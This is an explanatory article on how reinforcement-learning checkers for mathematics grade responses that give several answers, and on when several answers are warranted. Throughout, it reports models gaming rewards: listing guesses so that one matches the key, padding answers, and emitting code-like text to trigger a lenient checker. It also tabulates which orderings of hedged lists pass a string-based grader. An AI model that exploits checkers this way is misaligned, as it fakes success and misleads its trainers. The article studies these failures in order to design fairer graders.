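# Giving several candidate answers: fair response to an ambiguous problem or exploitation of the checker

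## What are the different ways of giving more than one answer?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a computer can check. A program compares the model's answer with a stored one and rewards the response if the two agree. Mathematics suits this method because many problems have a single number or expression as their answer, but some responses give several. A model may write the same value in two forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, give a separate count for each way of understanding the question, or list three guesses without choosing one. A program that only searches the text for a matching value cannot distinguish between these responses, so each earns the same reward if it contains the stored answer.

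The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which set out a complete training recipe for open language models. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 points when the answer was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. For the school word problems in the GSM8K dataset, the check compared the final number in the response with the dataset's own answer, called the key. The checker is whatever turns a response into a mark. It may be a short program or a judge model, which is a language model that follows written grading instructions.

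The approach became popular with *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek trained a model this way, with no human-written reasoning to imitate, and its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model had to put its final answer in a specified format, for instance inside a box, so that simple rules could check it. The box is usually made with the LaTeX command \boxed{}, which prints a frame around its contents, so a response that ends in \boxed{24} has 24 as its boxed answer.

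DeepSeek trained the model with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem the model writes a group of responses, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and the checker gives each one a reward r. Each response then receives an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Its formula doesn't include the true answer, so correctness affects training only through the checker's mark. Checkers make two kinds of mistakes. A false negative is a correct response marked wrong, and a false positive is a wrong response marked correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

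How much harm a checker's errors do depends on whether the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They planted errors in an otherwise perfect checker and trained two small models against it. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker passed any wrong answer close enough to the true one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every response earned the reward. A checker that passed anything containing the word "python" did far more damage. The model began writing code-like text with an arbitrary number as its output, and its real accuracy fell to near zero. None of the planted errors involved lists of answers, so the experiments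 support the general mechanism but don't show how readily a model would learn to exploit a checker by giving several answers.

*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports a case closer to listing answers, from pilot runs for a family of models that work with images and text. After more than 500 training iterations, the model would answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which amounts to eleven guesses. Some judge models gave such responses high reward.

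### Two problems and two ratios

The answer to "In how many ways can five people sit at a round table?" depends on which arrangements count as the same. If the seats are distinct, because they are numbered or because one of them faces the window, there are five choices for the first seat, four for the next and so on, which makes 5! = 120 arrangements. If rotations count as the same, only the order around the table matters. Each order appears five times among the 120, once for each rotation, so the count is 120/5 = 24. If mirror images also count as the same, as they would for beads on a bracelet, the 24 orders form pairs and the count is 12. Each count is easy to calculate, but the question doesn't say which reading to use.

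The other problem is hard, but its wording has only one reading and it has only one correct answer. The model gets 41, 43 or 47 on different attempts, and nothing in its work shows which is right.

The hard problem shows how training can reinforce a false positive. Suppose the model writes sixteen responses. Twelve commit to one number, and four of those are correct. The other four list 41, 43 and 47, and they pass because the checker accepts any response that contains the key. Eight of the sixteen earn the reward, so the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantage is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Every list therefore receives +1, while the committed answers, with four passes and eight fails, average −1/3. The update makes listing more probable, although the model is no nearer to solving the problem.

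Two ratios describe how well a set of answers fits a key. Precision is the share of the given answers that are in the key, and recall is the share of the key's answers that the response gives. For the equation x² = 4, whose key is {2, −2}:

- the response "2" has precision 1/1 and recall 1/2;
- the response "2, −2, 4" has precision 2/3 and recall 2/2.

An extra guess can lower precision but never recall, so a reward based on recall alone invites long lists.

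### Five kinds of response

The most innocent way to give more than one answer is to write one value in two *equivalent forms*, such as "1/2, or 0.5", which makes a single claim. Writing both can help because checkers often miss a correct value in an unexpected notation. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers and found that more than 99% of the responses they passed were correct, but that on average they rejected 14% of correct responses. Such a checker may not recognise 0.5π as the same angle as 90°. Settings also matter a good deal. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Equivalence also depends on the task. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* points out that 43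 and 43.0 are the same answer to a mathematics problem, but different answers if the task is to transcribe the text in an image.

A problem that asks for the solutions of x² = 4 requires both 2 and −2. These values form a *solution set*. Both are correct at once, and a response that gives only one is incomplete. The grading instructions for a judge model in *SCI-Verifier* (2025) accept such values in any order unless the problem specifies one, and count a partial match as incorrect. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a medical example to distinguish a solution set from a set of guesses. A patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The doctor suspects appendicitis or a kidney stone, and orders a blood count and a urinalysis. Both tests are appropriate, so both are correct answers, while the two diagnoses are competing candidates for one true diagnosis.

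A response to the round-table problem can attach a condition to each number: 24 if rotations count as the same, 120 if the seats are distinct, 12 if mirror images also count as the same. These are *answers by reading*. The response makes only these three conditional claims, and all of them are true. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, call a question ambiguous if it has several distinct interpretations that lead to different answers, and they train models to respond with interpretation-answer pairs. In one of their examples, about the history of Silesia, a question about Bohemian rule is followed by "What other state ruled it?" The answer is Greater Moravia if the questioner wants Bohemia's predecessor, or the early Polish state if the questioner wants its successor.

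Models seldom state the assumptions behind their answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined prompts that left out needed context and found that only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated what the model had assumed or noted that something was missing. The count comes from a text search for matching phrases, so it may have missed some unusual wordings. Even so, models usually either asked for clarification or answered as though the question were complete.

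A *self-correction* also leaves more than one answer in the text, but the response withdraws the earlier one. A model working on the hard problem might box 41, notice that it left out a case, and box 43. If it boxed three answers without withdrawing any, the response would be a list of guesses. Models trained with RLVR often correct themselves this way. In the best-known example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model breaks off in the middle of an algebra problem with "Wait, wait" and starts to re-evaluate its steps. Some checkers go by position. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reads the last box in the response, and on problems with integer answers it rejects ambiguous multiple answers.

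The remaining case, "41, 43 or 47", is a *hedge*, a list of rival answers to one reading of the problem, given without committing to any of them. A hedge can be honest. If the model really has narrowed the possibilities to three, the list reports this accurately, and a doctor's list of suspected diagnoses is useful for the same reason. The objection is to giving a hedge full credit, since a student who wrote three numbers in an exam would not expect the same mark as one who wrote only the right number. Some checkers reject hedges, including the one in *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of medical physics calculations, which fails any range or list of alternatives.

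Others have accepted such lists, and the effects showed in training. *MaskSearch* (2025) describes a question-answering system whose reward rose with the share of the answer key's words that appeared in the response. The model padded its answers with irrelevant text. The researchers then added a length penalty, but observed that the model could still exploit the reward by listing multiple answers within the limit. They don't report how often it did so.

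A single number can also be a guess. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures, without testing it in a training experiment, that a reward for matching the final answer favours guessing and checking over giving up, because the reward is the same whether the answer was derived or found by search. Such a guess still has to settle on one candidate, whereas a hedge can pass without doing so.

### Doubt about the question and doubt about the answer

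Behind "24, 120 or 12" lies doubt about what the question means, and behind "41, 43 or 47" doubt about the answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call these denotational and epistemic uncertainty. They picture an idealised system that first translates a question into a formal query and then looks the query up in a database. The system may be unsure which query the questioner intended, or it may have the right query and an incomplete database. If q is the question, d a possible meaning of it and a an answer, then

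P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) · P(d | q), summed over all meanings d.

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula applies. In the round-table problem, the model gives probability 0.6 to the reading in which rotations count as the same, 0.3 to distinct seats and 0.1 to the reading that also merges mirror images. It calculates correctly under each reading, so it produces 24 with probability 0.6, 120 with probability 0.3 and 12 with probability 0.1. In the hard problem, the model gives probability 1 to the only reading, but its attempts produce 41 with probability 0.6, 43 with probability 0.3 and 47 with probability 0.1. The answers to both problems have the same set of probabilities, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell which problem was ambiguous, however many samples they drew.

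Experiments by Cole and colleagues support this. They found that the probabilities a model assigned to its answers helped somewhat in detecting gaps in its knowledge, but not in detecting ambiguity in the question. Their best method for predicting ambiguity from the model's outputs was right 58% of the time on a dataset where 53% of the questions were ambiguous, so always guessing "ambiguous" would have done nearly as well. They worked mainly with PaLM, a Google model now several generations old, but a better model would not fix the problem in the formula.

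*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) shows that disagreement among answers can mislead in both directions. A model that has learned only the textbook formula for circular arrangements might answer 24 under every reading of the round-table problem, so its answers would not reveal the ambiguity. A model that is sensitive to phrasing might give different answers to two paraphrases of the hard problem, which would then look ambiguous. The paper instead has a model list the possible interpretations, without answering any of them, and measures how many distinct ones there are. This method improved on the best answer-based method but is still a weak detector, scoring 63.3 against 60.9 averaged over three benchmarks, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect detection.

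The two doubts also call for different remedies. Ambiguity is a reason to ask the questioner what they meant, while missing knowledge is a reason to express uncertainty, use a tool or improve the model. In a training run on mathematics problems there is usually nobody to ask, and giving an answer for each reading is the nearest substitute. Yet if the key for the round-table problem lists only 24, the reply "24, 120 or 12" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, the same as "41, 43 or 47" when one of those numbers is the key. A checker that compares only the numbers must therefore pass both replies, which rewards a guess, or fail both, which penalises a model for pointing out that the question was incomplete.

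## How do graders read a response that contains several answers?

A typical checker first selects the part of a response that counts as the answer, rather than comparing every number with the key. When a response gives several answers, that selection often decides the mark. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a page of documentation for its reinforcement learning software, divides a rule-based checker's work into four steps. The program extracts the answer from the response, converts it and the key into comparable forms, tests whether they match, and turns the result into a reward. A list of answers can cause an error at any of the first three steps.

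### Finding the answer

DAPO is an open recipe for training models on mathematics by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) is an adapted version of the checker that comes with DAPO's problems. The program keeps only the last 300 characters of the response. According to a comment in the code, this is enough because the longest answer in MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, has 159 characters. The program then looks in those 300 characters for the word "Answer" followed by a colon and takes the rest of the line. If several lines match, it uses the last one, and if none does, the response earns 0.

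This is a last-answer rule, and it suits self-corrections. If a model writes "Answer: 41" and later "Answer: 43", only 43 counts. But the 300-character limit can penalize caveats that follow the answer. Suppose a model replies to the round-table problem with "Answer: 24" and then explains that the count would be 120 if the seats had numbers. If the explanation exceeds 300 characters, or about fifty words, the answer line falls outside the text that the program searches, and the response gets no credit. Putting the same explanation before the answer line would not affect the score.

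The code also has a strict mode, which checks only the last 100 characters of the response. It finds the last \boxed command there and counts opening and closing braces until they balance, so that a fraction inside the box doesn't cut the answer short. The contents must match the key character for character. If the key is "2, -2", a box containing "2,-2" fails because it lacks the space after the comma.

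XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, has a checker for the school problems in GSM8K with a "flexible" mode that takes the last number it finds. A response that ends "24, or 120 if the seats are numbered" therefore counts as 120. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, the reward function for competition problems in TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, reads the first pair of answer tags in the response. A model that corrected itself in a second pair would still be graded on its first attempt. The function also gives a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in valid tags, against 1 for a correct one.

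*Math-Verify*, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, searches a response by trying a list of patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. When a pattern matches in several places, the checker tries the last place first. It returns the first match that it can convert into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

On this description, the parser selects only one match to be compared with the key, so a response that boxes 41, 43 and 47 separately shouldn't pass merely because one box holds the right number. That match may not be the last answer in the text, because a specific pattern found early takes precedence over a general one found late. If the last match can't be converted, the program tries another, which may be an answer that the response has already withdrawn.

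Two teams that both report using Math-Verify may be marking different parts of the same response if their settings differ. Hugging Face recommends telling the model to box its answer and giving boxes the highest priority in the search. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, part of a framework for building AI agents, gives boxes the highest priority when it parses the answer key but uses the default priority when it parses the response.

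### Comparing the answer with the key

The DAPO checker puts the key and the extracted line through the same clean-up and then compares the two strings. It keeps only the text after the last equals sign. It deletes spaces, units and some common words, so that "24 ways" becomes 24. If the line contains dollar signs, which mark off formulas in LaTeX, it keeps only the first formula. Finally, if nothing but digits and commas remains, it deletes the commas, so that 1,000 becomes 1000. Each step makes sense for a single number, but lists come out strangely:

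| Key | Text after "Answer:" | String that the program compares | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | `41, 43, 47` | `414347` | fail |
| 43 | `$41$, $43$ or $47$` | `41` | fail |
| 43 | `$43$, $41$ or $47$` | `43` | pass (false positive) |
| 43 | `n = 41, n = 47 or n = 43` | `43` | pass (false positive) |
| 2, -2 | `2, -2` | `2,-2` | pass |
| 2, -2 | `-2, 2` | `-2,2` | fail (false negative) |
| 2, -2 | `x = 2, x = -2` | `-2` | fail (false negative) |
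| 1, 2 | `12` | `12` | pass (false positive) |

The same three guesses can pass or fail depending on their order and punctuation. The grader counts the first guess when each has its own dollar signs, and the last when they are joined by equals signs. A complete and correct solution set fails if the model lists the values in a different order from the key. In the bottom row, the key has lost its comma, so a set of two small numbers has become the number 12. These marks follow from the code and don't show how often a model writes such lines. They do show that a program designed for single answers can grade lists in ways that nobody intended.

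Math-Verify avoids most of this because it compares mathematical objects instead of strings. In Hugging Face's example, the key is {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} and the program accepts the response {1, 2, 3, 4}. For finite sets, it tests equality and compares the elements, so order shouldn't matter and an extra guess should make the match fail. The documentation gives no rule for a list without braces, such as "2, −2", so a team whose keys include solution sets would have to test how its version converts such a list.

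The comparison is also deliberately asymmetric. If the key is the interval (1, 2) and the response is the inequality 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify rejects the response, although both describe the same numbers. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could learn to copy it from the question. Math-Verify does accept an interval when the key is an inequality. When the key is a number, it also accepts a chain of equal expressions that ends in that number, but it doesn't accept the number alone when the key is the chain.

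A program that calls the comparison must therefore pass the answer key first, as a comment in the CAMEL-AI code warns. The PyTorch function passes the response first. According to Hugging Face's account of the two cases, this order would wrongly pass the copied inequality and wrongly fail the chain that ends in the right number.

A key can hold several answers even when a response may give only one. LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, has an exact-match test that gives credit if the model's answer equals any of several stored targets. An any-match rule, by contrast, accepts several answers from the model. If the key for the round-table problem held 24, 120 and 12, a response could choose any reading and pass with its one number, but "24, 120 or 12" would fail because it equals none of the three targets.

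### Same responses, different marks

How much can these choices matter for an ordinary test score? *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) offers a direct comparison. It used two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and sampled eight responses to each problem in MATH-500. Three checkers then marked the same 4,000 responses from each model:

- Scorer A, the DAPO checker in its original form, looks for the "Answer:" line in the last 300 characters and compares strings.
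- Scorer B does the same but falls back on the boxed answer if it finds no such line.
- Scorer C is Math-Verify with its default settings.

The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 had learned in its earlier training to box its answers, and it often did only that. Scorer A gave Qwen3-8B 18.55%, Scorer B 78.15% and Scorer C 96.35%. The fallback to the box in Scorer B thus added almost 60 points, and the change to Math-Verify in Scorer C added another 18. On the much harder AIME problems from 2024, the fallback raised the score from 5% to 73.33%, but Math-Verify added only 2.5 points. The answers to those problems are whole numbers, which leave less room for different notations.

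The post attributes the whole gap between B and C to Math-Verify's ability to recognise equal expressions. It gives convincing examples, such as Scorer B rejecting 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. But Math-Verify also has its own way of finding the answer in a response, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recognising equal expressions. A higher score also doesn't prove that every extra mark was deserved. In one of the listed examples, the key is (x − 1)² and the response is x² − 2x + 1. These are equal for every x, but if the problem asked for the factorised form, the response just repeats the question. Math-Verify is meant to prevent this kind of copying for inequalities.

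A second comparison shows that the choice of checker can change the apparent effect of training. The post re-marked both models after 100 steps of CRISP, a method that trains a model to give shorter solutions:

| Model on MATH-500 | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before CRISP | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
| Qwen3-8B after CRISP | 84.97% | 85.70% | 93.00% |
| Qwen3-14B before CRISP | 35.05% | 71.73% | 94.53% |
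| Qwen3-14B after CRISP | 84.17% | 84.55% | 91.00% |

The smaller model gained 66 points under Scorer A but lost 3 under Scorer C. Most of the apparent gain came from format. The trained model wrote plainer answers and more often ended with an "Answer:" line, sometimes with no box. Math-Verify could not extract some of those plain answers, such as a name or a letter.

To recover them, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* adds a Scorer D, which runs Math-Verify on the whole response and again on the "Answer:" line alone, and passes the response if either check succeeds. This rescued 129 of the smaller model's 4,000 responses after training, or 3.2 points, nearly all of the loss. The repair is sensible for a model that writes its answer once or repeats it in another format, but it also lets a model submit two different answers. A model could box 41, write "Answer: 43" underneath, and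 pass if either number were right. The post reports no such responses, and CRISP doesn't use the correct answers as a reward, so its training gave the model no incentive to produce them. In an RLVR run, the same checker would reward such a response whenever either answer was right.

As in this example, designers typically make a checker tolerant to stop it from rejecting correct responses, which is a real problem. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, the first version of the study that found an average of 14% of correct responses rejected, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show where these rejections occur. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label whether each one agreed with the key. On a sample of 200, its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The recall of rule-based checkers, meaning the share of correct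 responses they accept, fell to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a newer and more varied dataset, so they rejected more than a fifth of the correct responses.

The losses were also larger for stronger models. Math-Verify recognised about 92% of the correct responses from two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and a larger share of those from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only the stronger models can solve, because their answers are often complicated expressions that can be written in many ways. If they are right, rigid checkers will reject a larger share of correct responses as models improve, and the pressure to loosen the checkers will increase.

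One remedy is to have a judge model review the rejected responses. Huang and colleagues tested several small judges on responses that Math-Verify had rejected. A judge that marked at random had an average precision of 0.17, which implies that about one in six of these responses was correct. The best judge, which had been trained for this task, found 86% of the correct responses, and about one in ten of the responses it accepted was wrong. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without this training found 59%, and about one in five of the responses it accepted was wrong. Because the rule-based checker had already handled the easy cases, the combined system still had a precision above 98%, and its recall rose by about 3 percentage points on average.

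That looks like a good tradeoff for marking a fixed set of responses, but the evidence is weaker for training, where some judges proved easy to fool. The precision figures also come from models that had not been trained against the checker being tested, so they don't show how a rule-based checker or a judge would score responses from a model that had learned to list its guesses.

### Written instructions for judge models

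A judge model can read the words around the numbers, so in principle it can recognise a self-correction or a condition. How it treats them depends on its instructions, and many instructions don't cover this. Hazy Research's *math500*, a grading module from a Stanford laboratory, gives the judge the response and the key and has it determine whether they are equivalent. The prompt covers equivalent forms and different methods of solution but has no rule for a response with several answers, so the judge has to decide whether "41, 43 or 47" is equivalent to 43.

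The module doesn't show the judge the problem either. If a response gives 24 for one reading and 120 for another, the judge can't check whether the problem allows both readings. The program tries up to three times to get a usable verdict. If all three attempts fail, a model extracts an answer from each text and the program compares the results. The extraction prompt specifies the last box when there are several. The program could therefore grade the same list of answers by two different rules, depending on whether the judge returned its verdict in the right format.

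Factual question answering has more detailed rules. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's influential SimpleQA benchmark, which contains 4,326 short questions and uses a judge model to mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer in some way, even tentatively. A response that neither contains the whole reference answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted.

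One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is graded incorrect, even though it contains the right name. A response that gives Weghorst and adds, with some doubt, that van Dijk may have scored too is also graded incorrect. The grading prompt treats guesses presented as alternatives the same way. If a model is asked to name Barack Obama's children and offers "Malia and Sasha" as one of three possible pairs, its response is marked incorrect.

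This strict rule assumes that each question has only one answer. Wei and colleagues tried to ensure this. Their question writers could not ask where the Obamas met, for example, because Chicago and a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask for the city or the company. Some ambiguity still remained. When a third person answered 1,000 of the questions again, the team traced 2.8% of the results to faults in the data. Some questions didn't specify whether a distance was by road or by air. Another asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, which happened in both 2014 and 2015. The best response would give both years, but if the key listed only one, the judge could treat the other as a contradiction.

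A year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) reduced the dataset to 1,000 questions and rewrote parts of the grading prompt, including the rule for lists. To find the old prompt's weak points, the researchers had the old judge grade each response ten times at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the recurring causes. The old prompt evidently didn't make clear whether such a response was a wrong answer or no answer.

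Under the new prompt's commit rule, a response may mention several candidates if it eventually settles on one, and the judge then marks that one. A response that never settles counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues say the rule is meant to keep a model from benefiting by listing guesses in the hope that one is right. The new prompt also moves the three possible pairs of Obama children from the examples of incorrect responses to the examples of responses not attempted.

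The two prompts differ most over a response that mentions a wrong candidate and then rejects it. For example, a model might write that the scorer could have been van Dijk, but that Weghorst is more likely. The tentative mention of van Dijk could count against the response under the 2024 prompt, but the response passes under the 2025 prompt. This suits a model that reasons openly before it settles on an answer. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect under both prompts because it asserts all three names together rather than offering them as alternatives.

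Neither prompt includes an example of a response that gives a separate answer for each reading of the problem. The 2024 prompt might be more lenient with such responses. "24 if rotations count as the same, 120 if the seats are distinct" contains the key, 24, and the true statement about distinct seats doesn't contradict it, so a careful judge could mark the response correct. Under the commit rule, the same response gives two candidates without choosing one, which suggests a grade of "not attempted". A model could avoid this by committing to one reading and mentioning the other, since under the new prompt the judge should ignore extra information that doesn't contradict the key. But the model would then have to guess which reading the key uses.

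The problem rarely arises in SimpleQA Verified, because Haas and colleagues removed questions that were clearly ambiguous or whose sources supported different answers. This step and corrections to other entries reduced the dataset from 1,218 questions to 1,117. With ambiguous questions gone, an uncommitted list usually reflects missing knowledge, so the commit rule is fair. In a set of mathematics problems that nobody has screened this way, such a list may instead reflect ambiguity in the problem, and the rule may be unfair.

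Wei and colleagues give some evidence of how reliably judges follow such rules. They read 300 marked responses and disagreed with only two of the marks. The judge did less well in their exercise with the third person. It marked 56 of that person's 1,000 answers as incorrect, but 15 of those were right. Haas and colleagues don't report how often the new wording on hedges changed a mark. They do report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4 after another change, which replaced exact numerical keys with acceptable ranges.

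Another way to deal with lists is to tell the model not to write them. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes how the research organisation runs the same benchmark with Google's grading prompt. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch has added a short instruction to each question. The instruction presents the test as a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer, and ends "Give your single best guess." Epoch chose the wording after trying nine candidate instructions on 12 models.

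The instruction's main purpose was to stop models from declining to answer. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the scores reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge. With it, the average rate of declining among the models Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI doesn't report how many responses were lists of candidates before the instruction was added. It counts only the share of correct responses, so a list that doesn't commit to one answer scores the same as a wrong answer. The instruction at least gives the model advance warning of this, unlike a hidden grading rule.

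### Five responses under four rules

The table below applies four rules to the five kinds of response. It assumes that each answer is in its own box, that the checker matches equal values in any notation, and that a hedge does not deserve full credit. The set comparison accepts a response only if its boxed answers, taken together, equal the key. The judge model follows the commit rule from SimpleQA Verified and, unlike the judge in Hazy Research's module, is also given the problem.

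| Response | Key | Last-answer rule | Any-match rule | Set comparison | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent forms: 1/2, or 0.5 | 1/2 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Solution set: 2 and −2 | 2, −2 | fail (false negative) | pass | pass | pass |
| Answers by reading: 24 if rotations count as the same, 120 if the seats are distinct, 12 if mirror images also count as the same | 24 | fail (false negative) | pass | fail (false negative) | fail (false negative) |
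| Self-correction: 41, withdrawn, then 43 | 43 | pass | pass | fail (false negative) | pass |
| Hedge: 41, 43 or 47 | 43 | fail | pass (false positive) | fail | fail |

Some of these marks depend on details of the examples. Under the last-answer rule, the hedge would pass if 43 came last, and the answers by reading would pass if 24 did. The any-match rule makes only one mistake in the table, but it would also pass a response that gave only 2 as the solution of x² = 4, and one that found 43 and then wrongly changed it to 41.

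The set comparison marks the self-correction wrong only because it collects every box. If the model puts its whole final answer in one box, a program can take the last box and compare it with the key as a set. This gives the same five marks as the judge model with far less compute. The judge is still useful when a model ignores the format or writes an expression that the program can't parse.

None of the four rules distinguishes the response that gives an answer for each reading of the problem from the one that hedges. The judge model at least has access to the conditions attached to 24, 120 and 12, but the commit rule doesn't instruct it to use them.

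Changing the key would help more than changing the rule. If the key for the round-table problem were the set {24, 120, 12}, the set comparison would pass a response that gives one answer for each reading and still fail the hedged response to the hard problem, whose key contains only 43. It would also fail a response that gave just 24, unless the checker accepted any single value from the key too, as the exact-match test in LM Evaluation Harness does. Either way, whoever writes the key has to know in advance that the problem has three readings.

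## When does a mathematics problem warrant more than one answer?

A response should give several answers if the problem asks for several, or if the wording has several readings and nothing shows which one the questioner meant. It should match each answer to a reading only in the second case. Problems can also lack a condition, contain a contradiction or have a wrong answer key, and listing several answers fixes none of these faults.

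### Problems that ask for several answers

For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled about 250,000 problems for reinforcement learning and tried to keep only those with a single correct answer. However, one of their sample problems asks for the angles at which the parabola y = x² − x meets the x-axis, and its answer key lists two values, 3π/4 and π/4. These are the angles of the tangents at x = 0, where the slope is −1, and at x = 1, where the slope is 1. Together they form a solution set, so a good response gives both without conditions.

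Even this problem's answer depends on a convention. Textbooks often define the angle between two lines as the acute one, which makes the answer π/4 at both crossings. A model that follows that definition would give one value, and a checker that compares sets would mark that answer wrong.

Some problems have several correct answers but ask for only one. If the question is "Name an integer whose square is 4", then 2 is a complete response and so is −2. The key {2, −2} looks the same as the key for "Solve x² = 4", so a checker needs a record of whether the problem asks for all the values or any one of them. A solution set can also be infinite. One key in *Omni-MATH*, a collection of olympiad problems, is "all positive integers n" whose prime factors leave remainder 1 on division by 4. A good response describes the whole set, and that description counts as one answer. *Correct Prediction, Wrong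 Steps?* (2026) drops problems with infinite solution sets from its tests because its program can't score them.

A problem with several parts needs an answer to each part. In another sample from *Big-Math*, the task is to find the sum 1/2! + 2/3! + … + n/(n+1)! and its limit as n grows. The sum is 1 − 1/(n+1)! and the limit is 1, but the answer key lists only the limit. The best response gives both results and labels them. A checker that reads only the last answer would accept this response, because the limit comes last, but a checker that compares the set of all boxed answers with the key would reject it.

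### Problems that leave something open

Mathematical terms often have more than one accepted definition. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a language model to flag ill-formed questions. One example in the prompt is a request for the covariance of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 4, 5). Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. The calculation multiplies each pair's deviations from the two means and adds the products, which here gives 5. Dividing this by 4, the convention for a whole population, gives a covariance of 1.25, while dividing by 3, the convention for a sample, gives about 1.67.

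This is the clearest case for giving one answer for each reading. There are only two conventions, both standard, and a reader who sees both values can pick the right one. The round-table problem is similar. If the context favours one convention, as a chapter on sample statistics would, a single answer with its assumption stated is enough.

The same prompt has an example with a missing condition. A car accelerates uniformly from rest, and the solver must find how far it travels without being given the acceleration a or the time t. The distance is at²/2, which could be any positive number. A good response gives this formula and says that a and t are missing. A model could also write "50 metres if the acceleration is 4 m/s² and the time is 5 seconds", which is true but useless because nothing in the problem suggests those values. An extra answer is therefore justified only if the wording of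 the problem supports it, even when its condition is stated.

A contradictory problem has no correct answer. Suppose a problem asks for the diagonal of a rectangle with perimeter 20 and area 30. No such rectangle exists, because a rectangle with perimeter 20 has an area of at most 25. The algebra still produces an answer, though. The sides a and b would satisfy a + b = 10 and ab = 30, so a² + b² = 10² − 2 × 30 = 40 and the diagonal would be √40. The best response points out the contradiction, but the checker would fail that response if the problem's writer missed the contradiction and put √40 in the answer key.

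### Clear problems with wrong keys

*ASyMOB* (2025) describes a faulty answer key in OlympiadBench, another collection of olympiad problems. The problem gives log₂ x − 2 log₂ y = 2 and asks for y as a function of x. The worked solution correctly reaches y = ½√x, but the stored answer is "½, √x", where a stray comma makes one expression look like a solution set.

A problem with a wrong answer key still has one reading and one correct answer, so a response has no reason to give more. The model has no access to the key anyway. If it lists alternatives and one of them matches the wrong key, the reward reinforces both a false answer and the habit of listing.

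Wrong answer keys can make easy problems look hard. *RREDCoT* (2026) inspected by hand the simple-seeming problems in its training set that were labeled "hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of them had wrong keys, so models' correct answers had presumably been marked wrong. *RREDCoT* then kept only problems with a worked solution.

### How often are mathematics problems ambiguous?

In direct counts, around 1% of mathematics problems are ambiguous. *KisMATH* (2025) drew 1,000 problems at random from the GSM8K test set and examined those where the answer from OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the key. It found 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong keys. This method misses ambiguous questions where o3's answer matches the key, so 0.9% is better understood as a minimum.

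*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) reports a larger audit, in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters reviewed 38,272 problems from the training collection OpenMathReasoning. The team removed 4,471 of them. The main fault in 433, or 1.13% of all the problems reviewed, was ambiguity or an unspecified configuration. Others needed a missing figure or had an answer key written in prose. The team counted each removed problem under only one fault, so the number with some ambiguity may be higher.

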